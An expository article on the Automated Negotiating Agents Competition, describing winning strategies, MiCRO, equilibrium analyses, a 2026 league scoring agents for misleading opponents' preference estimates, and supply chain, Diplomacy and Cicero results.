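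Like HardHeaded, CUHKAgent held out without misrepresenting anything. Baarslag and colleagues describe it as trying to avoid exploitation while making its proposals as acceptable as possible. BRAMAgent2, which came fifth of eight, was the clearest case of deliberate concealment in that final. Its designers said that one of its aims was to interrupt other agents' attempts to model it.

The organisers also compared the 2012 finalists with the leading agents of 2011, HardHeaded and Gahboninho, using only scenarios with a reservation value of zero. HardHeaded would have come fifth of ten and Gahboninho seventh. IAMhaggler2012 produced the highest joint utility of any finalist but came seventh of eight in the actual competition. Baarslag and colleagues concluded that being too nice is a disadvantage among programs, because uncooperative ones exploit it.

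### Later winners

In the three-party years, the winners were Atlas3 (2015), Caduceus (2016), PonPoko (2017) and AgreeableAgent2018. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) ran the winners other than Caduceus against one another and an agent of their own on ten of the 2015 scenarios. The winners differed in how tough they were. Atlas3 reached a deal in 99% of its negotiations and AgreeableAgent2018 in 98%, compared with 90% for PonPoko, but PonPoko's deals were worth 0.88 to it on average, compared with 0.77 for Atlas3's.

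How well a tough agent did depended on its opponents. PonPoko averaged 0.92 against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, but 0.75 against two copies of itself.

In 2022, 19 agents met each opponent 50 times in a row, with a new random scenario each time. They knew which opponent they were facing and could store any information they liked. DreamTeam109Agent won with a score of 0.7247. For each opponent, it set the top percentage of deals it would accept, and raised that percentage if earlier sessions had gone badly. It also tracked how fast the opponent usually replied, and accepted whatever was on offer when it judged that the last round had come.

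SuperAgent, which came third, also used concealment. It made friendlier offers near the end of a session, but randomised them so that opponents couldn't learn to wait for them. Tjaronchery10Agent tried to establish a reputation by refusing to concede in its first few meetings with an opponent, then softened if this hadn't worked after three sessions. It came seventeenth when Renting reran the tournament.

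The 2024 rules removed much of the uncertainty. Each agent knew both utility functions but not its opponent's reservation value (ANAC, 2024). In the three-item negotiation, A would have known that B values X, Y and Z at 2, 3 and 5, so B couldn't have told a fixed-pie lie by pretending to want X most. A would still not have known whether B's reservation value was 4 or 6. If it was 4, B would settle for Z alone, which leaves A with 8, but if it was 6, B would need Y and Z, which leaves A with 5.

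Shochan won with an average advantage of 0.4051, barely ahead of UOAgent's 0.4038. Shochan also won the separate prize for deals close to the Nash solution, so an agent could do well for itself without lopsided deals.

In the 2025 challenge, one agent, called the centre, bargained with several opponents in turn, and its utility depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter collected offers and kept the value of the best one. In another, a buyer wanted a specific total quantity from several sellers. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie between RUFL and SAC Agent at 0.399. This score averages an agent's results in the two roles, and scores were far higher for the centre. RUFL scored 0.714 as the centre and 0.084 as one of the opponents.

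RUFL built a tree of possible future deals, gave each branch a probability based on its expected value, and cut the tree off at a fixed depth to save time. SAC Agent ignored future deals and used reinforcement learning to set how fast it conceded. Neither method involved misleading opponents. A job hunter that already has a good deal has a strong outside option, but it couldn't tell the next employer about that option or lie about it.

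### Which strategies survive when entrants can switch

A tournament measures how well an agent does against one particular set of rivals. To find out whether the 2011 winners were good choices more generally, Baarslag and colleagues used empirical game theory. They recorded the average utility of each of the eight finalists against every other finalist and against a copy of itself. They then assumed that each entrant could switch to any of these agents, and would do so if the switch raised its score by a statistically significant amount.

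With only two players, no equilibrium exists. Agent K is the best reply to Nice Tit-for-Tat, Gahboninho to Agent K, and Nice Tit-for-Tat to Gahboninho. Every starting point leads into this cycle, which does not include HardHeaded, the agent that won the competition.

HardHeaded did badly against itself. It averaged 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011 but 0.576 against its own copy. In the undiscounted scenario with the most possible deals, two copies never agreed. The only equilibrium in that scenario for a field of eight has seven copies of Gahboninho and one of HardHeaded. The lone HardHeaded gets the highest score, but another entrant that switched to HardHeaded would be worse off.

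Across all the scenarios together, 37% of the possible starting line-ups of eight players end with seven copies of Gahboninho and one of Nice Tit-for-Tat. The rest enter a cycle in which the copies of HardHeaded always score highest. Agents that refuse to concede could therefore keep winning, as long as enough of the others kept conceding.

In the same analysis, a gentler agent, IAMhaggler2011, did well in a scenario where most possible deals were far from efficient. More than half of the starting line-ups in that scenario led to a field made up entirely of IAMhaggler2011. Agents that concentrated on pressing the opponent often failed to find the deals that would have suited both sides.

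### MiCRO, an agent without an opponent model

Dave de Jonge introduced a much simpler strategy in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022). MiCRO stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. It has no parameters to tune and makes no attempt to estimate what the opponent wants or how it will behave. The complete algorithm is as follows:

1. Before bargaining starts, sort all possible deals from best to worst for oneself. Only the order matters, so MiCRO doesn't need exact utilities.
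2. On each turn, let m be the number of different offers made so far and n the number of different offers received.
3. Accept the latest offer if it is worth at least the reservation value and at least as much as the worst deal one is now willing to propose. That deal is the next one on the list if m ≤ n, and otherwise the last new one proposed.
4. If the offer isn't good enough and m ≤ n, propose the next deal on the list.
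5. If m > n, or if the next deal is worth less than the reservation value, repeat a randomly chosen earlier offer.

Suppose A and B both use MiCRO to divide the three items. A asks for everything, then for X and Y, then for X and Z. B asks for everything, then for Y and Z, then for X and Z. Neither has yet received an offer as good as the next deal on its own list. The next two deals on A's list are each worth 5 to it. If A offers to keep only X, B gets 8 and accepts. If A asks for Y and Z instead, the talks last slightly longer but still end in one of the two efficient deals that both agents can accept.

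*MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022) describes the version of MiCRO that de Jonge entered that year and reports that MiCRO outperformed the top agents of 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 in experiments. He concluded that the classic test scenarios might be too simple to reward sophisticated opponent models.

The reason is how the two sides' preferences lined up. MiCRO treats every new offer as a concession, however small, and answers with one of its own. If both agents lose utility at a similar rate as they move down their lists, matching each other step for step means they give up roughly equal amounts and reach a fair and efficient deal. As Renting explains, de Jonge found that in many of the 2012 and 2013 scenarios, two MiCRO agents would end up very close to the Nash solution. An opponent model could add little in those scenarios. But if one agent had a thousand deals almost as good as its favourite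 and the other, playing MiCRO, had only ten, the first could keep sending new offers while losing almost no utility, and MiCRO would give up much more in reply.

MiCRO also needs enough time and a list of possible deals short enough to sort. Sorting is its first step, and an agent could not have completed it with the 10³⁰ possible deals in the 2014 competition.

Some of the random scenarios were still balanced. Renting compared the joint utility of the deal that two MiCRO agents would reach with the highest joint utility available. The two were equal in about a third of the 2022 scenarios, and the shortfall was at most 0.025 in about half. Every agent did better in the balanced scenarios, but the ranking was much the same in the unbalanced ones, so balance doesn't explain MiCRO's position in the table. It does help to explain why modelling added so little.

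MiCRO came ninth of 19 in 2022, then second of 15 in 2023. De Jonge's own explanation is that MiCRO is hard to exploit but can't exploit weaker opponents. In Renting's results, MiCRO averaged 0.10 against ProcrastinAgent and 0.34 against BIUagent, while ChargingBoul scored 0.49 and 0.62 against the same opponents. Neither opponent finished in the top ten of the rerun. When an opponent stops making new offers, MiCRO stops too, and often neither gets anything.

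MiCRO looks much better if entrants can switch agents. Renting found two equilibria in which both players use the same agent, one with SuperAgent and the other with MiCRO. Two copies of MiCRO earn 0.820 each, compared with 0.767 for two copies of SuperAgent. ChargingBoul, the winner of the rerun, does not form an equilibrium with itself, because a player facing it would earn slightly more with MiCRO than with another ChargingBoul.

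Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to three parties. Their version makes a new concession only if both opponents have made at least as many as it has, since without this rule two flexible agents could keep conceding while the third did nothing. Accepting an offer also counts as a concession, because the talks could otherwise stall. This version averaged 0.814, compared with 0.805 for AgreeableAgent2018 and 0.758 for Atlas3, though the gap with AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance. Three copies of it also form an equilibrium, as do three copies of PonPoko, but the MiCRO copies earn more.

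### Learning and automatic configuration

Renting used the 2022 league to test whether memory helped. Eleven of the 19 agents adjusted their behaviour between sessions, and the top four in the rerun, which included a repaired version of one agent, had all done this. Renting then repeated the tournament but erased every agent's stored data after each session. DreamTeam109Agent fell from third to seventeenth, while SmartAgent did better.

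Rankings also depended heavily on which agents competed. Renting calculated the rankings for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19 entrants. ChargingBoul came first in about a third of them, and every agent came first in at least some. Rankings also shifted in the 2025 results on ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) page, where UFunAtAgent had only the eleventh-best qualifying score of the twelve finalists but came third in the final.

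Other entrants have used computers to choose or tune a strategy before the tournament. Meta-Agent, a 2012 finalist, contained almost no strategic code. Its designers, Litan Ilany and Kobi Gal, used the published 2011 results to train a program to predict which of that year's agents would do best in a given scenario. Meta-Agent then ran that agent. TheNegotiator Reloaded's team built it from bidding, modelling and acceptance components, and tested and optimised each one separately. Renting distinguishes two general approaches. A designer can write an agent with adjustable parameters and let an optimiser or reinforcement learning set them, or can train a program to select from existing agents.

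These methods could in principle produce deception that nobody intended. Optimising only for a high score will lead an agent to make misleading demands if it can make them and they raise the score. But SAC Agent's training controlled how fast it conceded, and Meta-Agent could only select from strategies that people had already written. That such agents did not learn to fake their preferences is therefore weak evidence that faking would have failed.

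### Why false preferences had little to offer

The way leading agents used their models of opponents' preferences gives a better reason to think that fake demands would often have failed. HardHeaded and CUHKAgent both decided how much to demand for themselves, then used the model to pick the deal at that level that the opponent would like best. An opponent whose fake demands made this model inaccurate would have received offers that were worse for itself.

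In the three-item case, suppose A works like CUHKAgent and currently insists on at least 7. It can keep everything, X and Y, or X and Z. If B has bargained straightforwardly, A's model ranks Z as B's favourite, so A offers Z, which is worth 5 to B and is acceptable. If B has pretended to want X most and Z least, A offers Y instead, which is worth 3 to B and is below its reservation value.

Fake demands could do more against an agent that based its concessions on an estimate of the opponent's gains or losses. Nice Tit-for-Tat used a model of the opponent to aim for the Nash solution, so a false model could have moved its target. ValueModelAgent, another 2011 finalist, estimated how much the opponent had given up and conceded in proportion. The two came seventh and eighth in the final. But their low scores don't show that anyone deceived them, since ValueModelAgent fell behind mostly in the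 two high-conflict scenarios, where it rarely reached a deal.

The league did not measure deception directly. Its main prizes rewarded an agent's own utility, the joint utility of both sides, or closeness to the Nash solution. None of these depends on whether an opponent's beliefs were accurate, so a misleading agent could get the same score as one that was merely stubborn.

The results do show that withholding concessions helped agents score higher but also caused some negotiations to fail. In Renting's rerun, 18% of negotiations ended without a deal, rising to 32% where the agents' interests conflicted most. ChargingBoul came first although it failed to reach a deal in 11% of its sessions. AgentFish failed in only 0.3% of its sessions but came sixteenth, with an average score of 0.59 for itself and 0.91 for its opponents.

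### Whether slow concession is a false signal

This account is arguably too kind to the winners, because an agent that barely moves until the last moment makes its limits look much tighter than they are. For nearly the whole session, for example, AgentLG, the runner-up in 2012, conceded no more than half the distance between the two sides' positions. When 0.05% of the time remained, about a tenth of a second, it proposed the best offer the opponent had made, provided that this beat its reservation value. An opponent that judged AgentLG's limit from its first 179 seconds would have badly underestimated how far it would concede.

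Such mistakes could also benefit the agent that caused them. Agent K used the offers it had already received to forecast what it would eventually get, so it lowered its demands when HardHeaded conceded little early on. When the two met in 2011, HardHeaded averaged 0.732 and Agent K 0.556.

But HardHeaded did even better against TheNegotiator, which had no model of its opponents and conceded according to how much time had passed. HardHeaded averaged 0.783 against it, and TheNegotiator averaged 0.651. Holding out worked without distorting any belief, because TheNegotiator had to choose between a poor deal and none. HardHeaded's highest average, 0.913, came against IAMhaggler2011, which forecast its opponents' concessions. False expectations may have contributed to that result, but IAMhaggler2011 also conceded more than any other finalist to an opponent that was already conceding.

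MiCRO gives a second reason to distinguish slow concession from deception. It makes the smallest concession it can, and an observer might well conclude that its limit is high. But its algorithm does not refer to what the opponent believes, and it would make the same offers to an opponent that drew no conclusions. The same is true of an agent that follows a fixed curve. Opponents can also learn to interpret the pattern correctly, as ChargingBoul does when it classifies an opponent as Boulware.

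The objection is stronger against agents that adjust their firmness according to whether the opponent is learning from it. Gahboninho did this within a session, and Tjaronchery10Agent tried it across sessions. Both acted firm but would give in if the opponent stood firm, so the tactic helped them only because the opponent might believe it. This is close to bluffing about one's limits, even though the agents sent only offers.

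The 2024 league was the best setting for studying such bluffs because the reservation value was the only thing agents could still hide. Its scores record how much each agent gained, but not how accurately its opponents estimated that value.

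## The 2026 league that scored agents on misleading each other

In 2026, ANAC's main league began to score how well agents understood each other. An agent earned points for its deal, and extra points if it understood its opponent's preferences better than the opponent understood the agent's. Baarslag announced the contest in March under the title "Deception in Bilateral Agent Negotiation". Loes Peters of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, organised it with ANAC's board.

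The bargaining itself was conventional. Two agents exchanged offers, without text, and neither knew the other's utility function or reservation value.

### Anna, Bart and the fruit basket

ANAC's call for entries illustrates the idea with Anna and Bart dividing a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If they bargain openly, Anna might propose that she takes the apples and cherries and Bart takes the bananas. Bart thinks this is unfair and asks for half the apples as well. Anna agrees and keeps the cherries and the other half of the apples.

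Now suppose Anna already knows that Bart loves bananas. She pretends they are her favourite too, then suggests a "compromise" in which Bart gets the bananas and she takes the apples and cherries. Bart thinks he is getting the fruit they both wanted most, so he accepts.

This is a fixed-pie lie. If Anna and Bart value their best, middle and worst fruits at 5, 3 and 2, as in the three-item case, the lie raises Anna's utility from 6.5 to 8 and lowers Bart's from 6.5 to 5.

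Anna proposes the same division in both versions, and her lie changes only whether Bart thinks the division is fair. The lie works because Bart judges an offer partly by what Anna seems to be giving up. It would gain her nothing against ANAC's sample agent, which doesn't judge offers that way and bases its bids on elapsed time. Unlike Anna, the league's entrants also had to work out the other side's preferences while disguising their own.

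### The scoring rule

Agent A's score from a negotiation with agent B is:

adv(A) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

Here adv(A) is A's advantage, as in other recent years. The fraction is A's share of one extra point, which the two agents divide. τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B's utility function, and τ(B) is the accuracy of B's estimate of A's. Both run from 0 to 1:

τ(A) = ½ × (1 + d)

where d is the Kendall rank correlation between A's estimate and B's true utilities. (ANAC's rules call τ a distance, although a higher value means a better estimate.)

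The Kendall correlation compares two rankings of the same deals. Take every possible pair of deals and check whether A's estimate puts the two in the same order as B's real preferences. If there are no ties, d is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and a random one scores about 0. ANAC uses a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

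d = (C − D) / √((N − T)(N − U))

C is the number of pairs in the right order, D is the number in the wrong order, N is the total number of pairs, T is the number of pairs that B values equally, and U is the number of pairs that have equal values in A's estimate.

The three-item negotiation has eight possible deals, which form 28 pairs. When B bargained straightforwardly, A's counting model ranked 27 pairs correctly, and the other pair was a tie in B's real preferences. The correlation was 27/√(27 × 28), or 0.98. When B pretended to want X most and Z least, the model ranked 21 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly, so the correlation was (21 − 6)/√(27 × 28), or 0.55.

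The score depends only on the order of the deals, so a model that correctly predicts which of two deals B prefers gets full credit for that pair, even if it badly misjudges by how much. Every pair also has equal weight, so misordering two deals that neither agent would accept counts as much as misordering the two they are contesting.

The agents divide the extra point even if they fail to reach a deal. But an agent that produces no estimate of the other's utility function gets a τ of 0 and no share of the point. Otherwise, an agent could avoid being misled by having no model of the other. Agents also have no reason to falsify their estimates, because a less accurate estimate lowers their own share.

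### What hiding and faking are worth

The table shows A's share of the extra point for different correlations.

| A's estimate of B | B's estimate of A: 0.6 | B's estimate of A: 0 (chance) | B's estimate of A: −0.6 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Suppose both estimates start with a correlation of 0.6, so both values of τ are 0.8 and each agent gets half a point. If A conceals its preferences so well that B can only guess, τ(B) falls to 0.5 and A's share rises to 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. If A gets B to believe roughly the opposite of the truth, τ(B) falls to 0.2 and A's share rises to 0.80. Successful misrepresentation adds 0.30 to A's share, compared with 0.12 for concealment.

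Modelling the opponent well also helps. If A improved its estimate from 0.6 to a perfect 1.0 while B's stayed at 0.6, A's share would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. Only the ratio of the two accuracies matters, so halving τ(B) has the same effect as doubling τ(A). But an agent whose τ is already 0.8 can raise it by at most a quarter, while its opponent's can fall to zero. A good modeller can therefore gain more by making its opponent's estimate worse than by improving its own.

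The two shares add up to 1 unless both values of τ are 0. If both agents successfully reverse each other's estimates, each is back at 0.50, but their false demands may have reduced the advantage they got from the bargaining. An honest agent facing a successful deceiver would get only 0.20, so each does better by faking as long as this reduces its advantage by less than 0.30, although the two gain nothing together.

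The final call for entries, *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition @IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026), describes the task as building agents that "negotiate and conceal", but the goal stated in the rules is to mislead. The score rewards both because it measures how wrong an opponent's estimate is, and an estimate can be wrong either because the agent misled the opponent or because it revealed little.

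### What false demands may cost

An agent that asks for things it doesn't want may end up with them. It also leaves itself fewer rounds to look for a good deal. The league's rules made these drawbacks easier to accept because the extra point was as large as the highest possible advantage, and an agent could keep it even if the negotiation failed.

Suppose a straightforward agent always reaches a deal with an advantage of 0.5 and gets half the extra point, for a total of 1.0. An agent that reverses its opponent's estimate gets 0.8 before counting any deal. If its deals are also worth 0.5, it needs to reach one in only 40% of its negotiations to match the straightforward agent. An agent that only hides its preferences gets 0.62 and needs a deal in about 77%. In an ordinary market, a trader that lost 60% of its deals by making odd demands would get nothing to offset the loss.

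The gains are smaller when deception is less successful, as in the three-item case. If both agents bargain straightforwardly, B's share is 0.50. If B asks for all three items every time, A's counting model treats them as equally important to B. The correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.86, and B's share rises to 0.52. Faking a preference for X raises B's share to 0.56. Getting item Y is worth 0.5 in advantage, so B should choose its demands mainly for their effect on the deal.

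B's lie barely affects the correlation because both agents prefer more items to fewer, and A's model correctly reflects that preference whatever B does. An estimate could be much less accurate if the issues had no natural order. For example, if two agents were choosing the colour and style of a shared car, A couldn't assume that B prefers red to blue.

B also has to get the deal it actually wants, which usually means eventually asking for it. In the three-item case, B stops pretending and demands Y and Z. A's counting model then adds one to each, and its correlation recovers from 0.55 to 0.64.

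The same demand would mislead a different kind of model, described in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026). This model keeps a list of hypotheses about how the opponent weighs the issues and options. It assumes that the opponent lowers its target over time, and it favours hypotheses under which each offer is worth about as much to the opponent as that round's target. B's five demands are actually worth 10, 5, 5, 7 and 8 to B. If B had A's values, they would be worth 10, 8, 8, 7 and 5, which looks like an ordinary series of concessions. B's last demand would therefore make the model favour the false hypothesis more strongly.

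### Defences, and the ban on memory

A designer who expected false demands could replace the concession assumption in that model. Every entrant in 2026 had reason to expect false demands, because the organizers had asked for them in the call for entries.

If A's demands consistently suggest the reverse of its preferences and B knows this, B can reverse its estimate, which changes the correlation from −0.6 to 0.6. A's share then falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If A's demands carry no information, B has nothing to reverse, and A keeps 0.62. Misleading B is therefore worse for A than concealing its preferences if B detects the deception. But B would need to know which opponents were lying, because reversing its estimate of an honest agent's preferences would make a good estimate bad.

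B could also ignore A's offers. ANAC's starter kit includes a simple agent that assumes the opponent's utility is the inverse of its own. No demand can mislead it, but it is wrong whenever the two sides have different priorities. In the three-item case, an agent using this assumption would estimate B's preferences with a correlation of 0.52. The model that B had deceived reached 0.55, so A gained little by taking B's false demands into account.

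The other two sample agents in the kit estimate an opponent's preferences from how often each option appears in its offers. Anyone could download these agents and test false demands against them before submitting their own. Some entrants probably designed their deceptions for this type of model, although confirming that would require checking their code.

Agents met the same opponents repeatedly but could not learn from earlier sessions, because the rules forbade them to save any information between negotiations. An agent could fall for the same trick again and again, and a deceiver couldn't find out which trick worked best on which opponent. Unlike in 2022, an agent could not acquire a reputation for false demands, so one of the main reasons for honesty in repeated trade was missing.

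### Entrants and standings

Before the official competition, ANAC (2026) published a leaderboard based on 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 (5,092), Snake (5,020), LIonel (4,921) and AdaptiveBathNegotiator (4,865). Scores were close, and the agent in twentieth place had 4,267.

The final results came from the official run, which had a different field from the leaderboard. Thirty-nine teams registered an agent, but ANAC lists only 32 for the official run. Five of the missing agents had incomplete metadata and names that broke the rules, and ANAC disqualified the other two because their teams submitted neither a report nor a description. Three of the missing agents, including Snake, had been in the leaderboard's top ten. At least two teams also had a different version of their agent in the official run. Since rankings in earlier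 years depended heavily on which agents took part, the leaderboard is a poor guide to who won.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) page lists the winners' announcement on 20 August 2026, at the competition's final session in Bremen. ANAC keeps the final standings in an archive.

Some agents on the leaderboard have names that suggest an intention to deceive, including MirageV144 (fifteenth), DecepTor (twenty-first) and Erman Conceal Negotiator (thirty-eighth). Names are weak evidence of an agent's methods, and the entrants' code and reports should be better. ANAC asked each team for a two-to-four-page report on how its agent chose bids to mislead the opponent, modelled the opponent and decided when to accept.

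The default agent that ANAC ran alongside the entrants came last, with 1,245 points. Between March and May, ANAC (2026) had run the same program in small trial tournaments, mostly against simple agents that conceded according to the time elapsed. It came first in six of nine trials with published scores, and a Boulware agent came first in the other three. An agent that conceded early scored below both the Boulware agent and a steady conceder in every trial. ANAC does not explain the scale of these scores, so a change in scoring could account for part of the default agent's drop to last place. The drop would also fit the pattern of earlier years, when an agent's success depended on its opponents.

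In the last trial, the Boulware agent scored 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations and the maximum of 10,000 in at least another quarter. The default agent's scores were much less extreme, with half between 2,600 and 7,097. Holding out still seems to have been a gamble in the 2026 scenarios, even before any agent tried to deceive another.

### Whether deception improved the deals

A combined score doesn't show whether an agent did well by negotiating or by deceiving. An agent that averages 1.2 could be a good negotiator with no particular talent for deception (an advantage of 0.7 plus 0.5 of the extra point) or a good deceiver that makes mediocre deals (an advantage of 0.4 plus 0.8 of the point). ANAC's starter kit reports advantage and deception separately when an entrant tests an agent, but the leaderboard shows only one number per agent.

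Separate scores for bargaining and for disguising preferences would help, but even if they rose together, that would not show that one caused the other. A skilled team might build an agent that does both well.

A spoiled estimate also may not lead to a better deal. An agent needed a model of its opponent to get a share of the extra point, but it didn't have to use that model in the bargaining. MiCRO did well in earlier leagues without one, and a team could have entered it in 2026 with a preference model attached solely to qualify for the extra point. An opponent that misled this model would have raised its own score, but MiCRO would have made the same offers and accepted the same deals.

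The published code allows a direct test. A researcher could run each agent against the same opponents twice, first normally and then with the opponents' estimates replaced by the agent's true preferences. If the agent's advantage fell in the second run, the drop would measure how much its disguise had helped it in the bargaining. Comparing the agent with a version that made no false demands would also show how much it had given up to maintain the disguise.

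### Paying for deception itself

In earlier leagues, creating a false belief in an opponent helped an agent only if it led to a better deal. The 2026 league rewarded the false belief itself. It therefore provides evidence of how well agents can mislead one another when they are rewarded for it. It is much weaker evidence that agents would choose to mislead when trading for profit, because a demand that misled the opponent could raise an agent's score while making its deals worse.

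Aydoğan and colleagues wrote that the organisers wanted to explore "the role of deception and its counter-measures" in automated negotiation. The scoring rule suits that purpose because it rewards agents both for deceiving opponents and for accurately estimating deceptive ones. A tournament also has an advantage over most real markets for studying deception, because the organisers know every agent's true utility function and can measure exactly how wrong its opponent's estimate was.

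Publishing the entries gives later designers a collection of deceptive agents to test their models against, but the collection is also available to anyone who wants to build a better deceiver. Under the rules, entrants could be disqualified for exploiting bugs in the code, and an agent could try to mislead its opponent only through its offers.

ANAC has not yet said whether it will reward deception again. ANAC (2026) expects the main league to return at the 2027 competition in Kyoto, from 7 to 13 August. The league's page for 2027 still shows the 2026 challenge, but as of October the organisers had not published the 2027 rules.

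## Supply chain, Diplomacy and Werewolf competitions

In three other ANAC leagues, agents could go beyond misleading demands and also break promises or lie about who they were. The leagues had very different rules about what happened to liars.

### Factories that have to deliver

In the Supply Chain Management League, each agent runs a factory in a chain that turns a raw material into a finished product. It buys from factories one step earlier in the chain and sells to factories one step later, in many private two-party negotiations at once. Factories at the two ends also get fixed contracts from the simulator, which supplies the raw material and buys the finished product. Each agent has to work out for itself what a deal is worth, based on its production costs, its stock and its other contracts. The agent with the highest profit wins.

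Agents take turns making offers about price and quantity, and also about delivery dates in the longer game, the Standard track. They can't send text, so an agent makes a false promise in this league by agreeing to a contract it can't fulfil.

*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 simulated market, in which an insurance company covered traders against a partner's breach of contract. The organisers soon dropped the insurer and relied on making breaches expensive.

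*Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A has agreed to sell 10 units at 5 dollars each but has only 6 in stock on the delivery day. The simulator makes A buy the other 4 on a spot market at 10 dollars each, which is the usual trading price of 7 dollars plus two surcharges (7 × 1.2 × 1.1, rounded up). A spends 40 dollars on goods for which it receives 20. One of the surcharges rises with an agent's past use of the spot market, so a seller that repeatedly promises goods it lacks pays more and more. The simulator also publishes A's name and the size of the shortfall. A buyer that can't pay goes bankrupt at once, and the simulator sells its stock to honour as many of its contracts as the money allows.

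Under these rules, an agent could still break a promise without penalty in one way, by refusing to sign a deal after agreeing to it. For example, it could accept offers from three suppliers and then sign only the cheapest. *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) prevented this by making every agreement binding automatically. It also replaced the spot market and the bankruptcy procedure with a simple penalty for falling short.

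The shorter OneShot track leaves even less room for bluffing. *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) restricts the price to two neighbouring whole numbers, so an agent gains at most 1 per unit by hiding its limit. Quantities matter more, because goods perish after a day. A factory pays to dispose of what it can't use and pays a penalty for what it can't supply. Exaggerating its needs is dangerous because any offer can become a contract. If a factory that needs 8 units asks each of four suppliers for 8, all four may accept, and it must pay for 32. But if it asks each for 2, a single refusal leaves it short.

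For some years, the league also had a collusion track, in which several copies of one agent could work together to corner the market. From 2022, the organisers scored each agent in this track by how much more it earned with its copies than alone. The rules classed it as cheating for an agent to do badly on purpose when alone to raise this score.

### Cautious winners

In ANAC's 2025 OneShot track, CostAverseAgent, Rchan and AlmostEqualAgent tied at about 1.09. The 2024 winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, ran alongside them and scored slightly higher. AS0 won the Standard track with 1.009, ahead of the 2024 winner, PenguinAgent, which scored 0.992.

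Aydoğan and colleagues report that, for the second year running, winners in both tracks relied on rules of thumb about the market rather than complex models of their opponents. AS0 set its minimum prices from expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that each contract should add to its profit. CostAverseAgent prioritized avoiding losses over making large gains. AlmostEqualAgent tried to reach deals quickly by sharing the surplus proportionally.

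LatticeOneshotAgent leads the OneShot track with 10,575 points on the 2026 season leaderboard on ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* page, followed by SBDOneShot with 10,551, but neither took part in the official competition. According to ANAC's detailed scores, each agent's result varied by more than 800 points from one simulation to another, so the 24-point gap over 380 simulations could easily be chance.

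Enforcement seems to have removed the gain from promising goods an agent can't deliver, because a shortfall normally costs more than the contract earns. But under the current rules the simulator moves the goods and money, so an agent never decides whether to honor a contract. The league therefore can't show how many agents would break one if they could do so without being penalized. The success of cautious agents also fits the theoretical prediction that an agent gains little by misstating its limits when its partners can trade with others. However, the narrow price range in the OneShot track would have produced the same pattern, so the cautious agents' success is only weak evidence for that prediction.

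### Asking for support in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Players talk, then submit their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. An attack often needs a neighbour's help, but the rules don't force players to keep their promises. England might offer to support a German fleet's move into Sweden and then not do it.

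ANAC ran a Diplomacy league from 2017 to 2019. Entrants wrote only a negotiating algorithm, which they placed on top of D-Brane, an existing program that could choose good orders but didn't negotiate. The algorithm could propose orders for itself and other players, for the current turn or later ones. In 2019, an agent could win outright only if four copies of it outperformed three copies of plain D-Brane and it then beat the other entrants.

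No entrant in any of the three years managed this. In the 2019 test against plain D-Brane, the baseline scored 15.15 and the five entrants between 14.47 and 14.75. When the entrants met one another, only one of them did better than D-Brane:

| Agent | Score against the other entrants | Its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 | 4,393 |
| D-Brane, without negotiation | 5.56 | none |
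| DipBrain | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| BackstabAgent | 4.20 | 6,585 |

Oslo A used D-Brane to choose the moves it would make without any deals, then asked the other players to support those moves. Its designers had also meant it to answer other agents' proposals, but bugs prevented this, so it received help without ever promising any. This worked only when other players were willing to accept, and four copies of Oslo A could not make a single deal with one another. The official winner was Saitama, although its many deals left it worse off than a program that made none. No agent had passed both tests, so the organisers' backup rule gave the prize to the agent with the most accepted proposals.

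Aydoğan and colleagues don't say whether an agent could break a deal in the league. Oslo A had to query D-Brane for the orders it would choose if there were no agreements, so D-Brane probably took agreements into account when choosing orders. If so, betrayal would have required more than a dishonest negotiating algorithm. The bigger obstacle was that most entrants made no proposals for future turns. Two players in Diplomacy can rarely both gain at once, so one usually has to help now in return for a favour later. Agents that never made such trades had few promises worth breaking, so we can learn little from the league about whether breaking them would have helped. ANAC discontinued the league after 2019.

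### How much Cicero owed to its words

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy against people, negotiating in English. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero chose a set of intended moves, then used a language model to write messages based on them. Its promises therefore reflected its plans when it wrote them, but it could change those plans later.

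It was unclear whether Cicero won by talking or by choosing good moves, so Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and three other universities, tested it again in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven players could send messages. Messages helped most when they were restricted to game moves, but even then they gained the senders 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia.

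The researchers then ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. It would have won about 14 by chance, because its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

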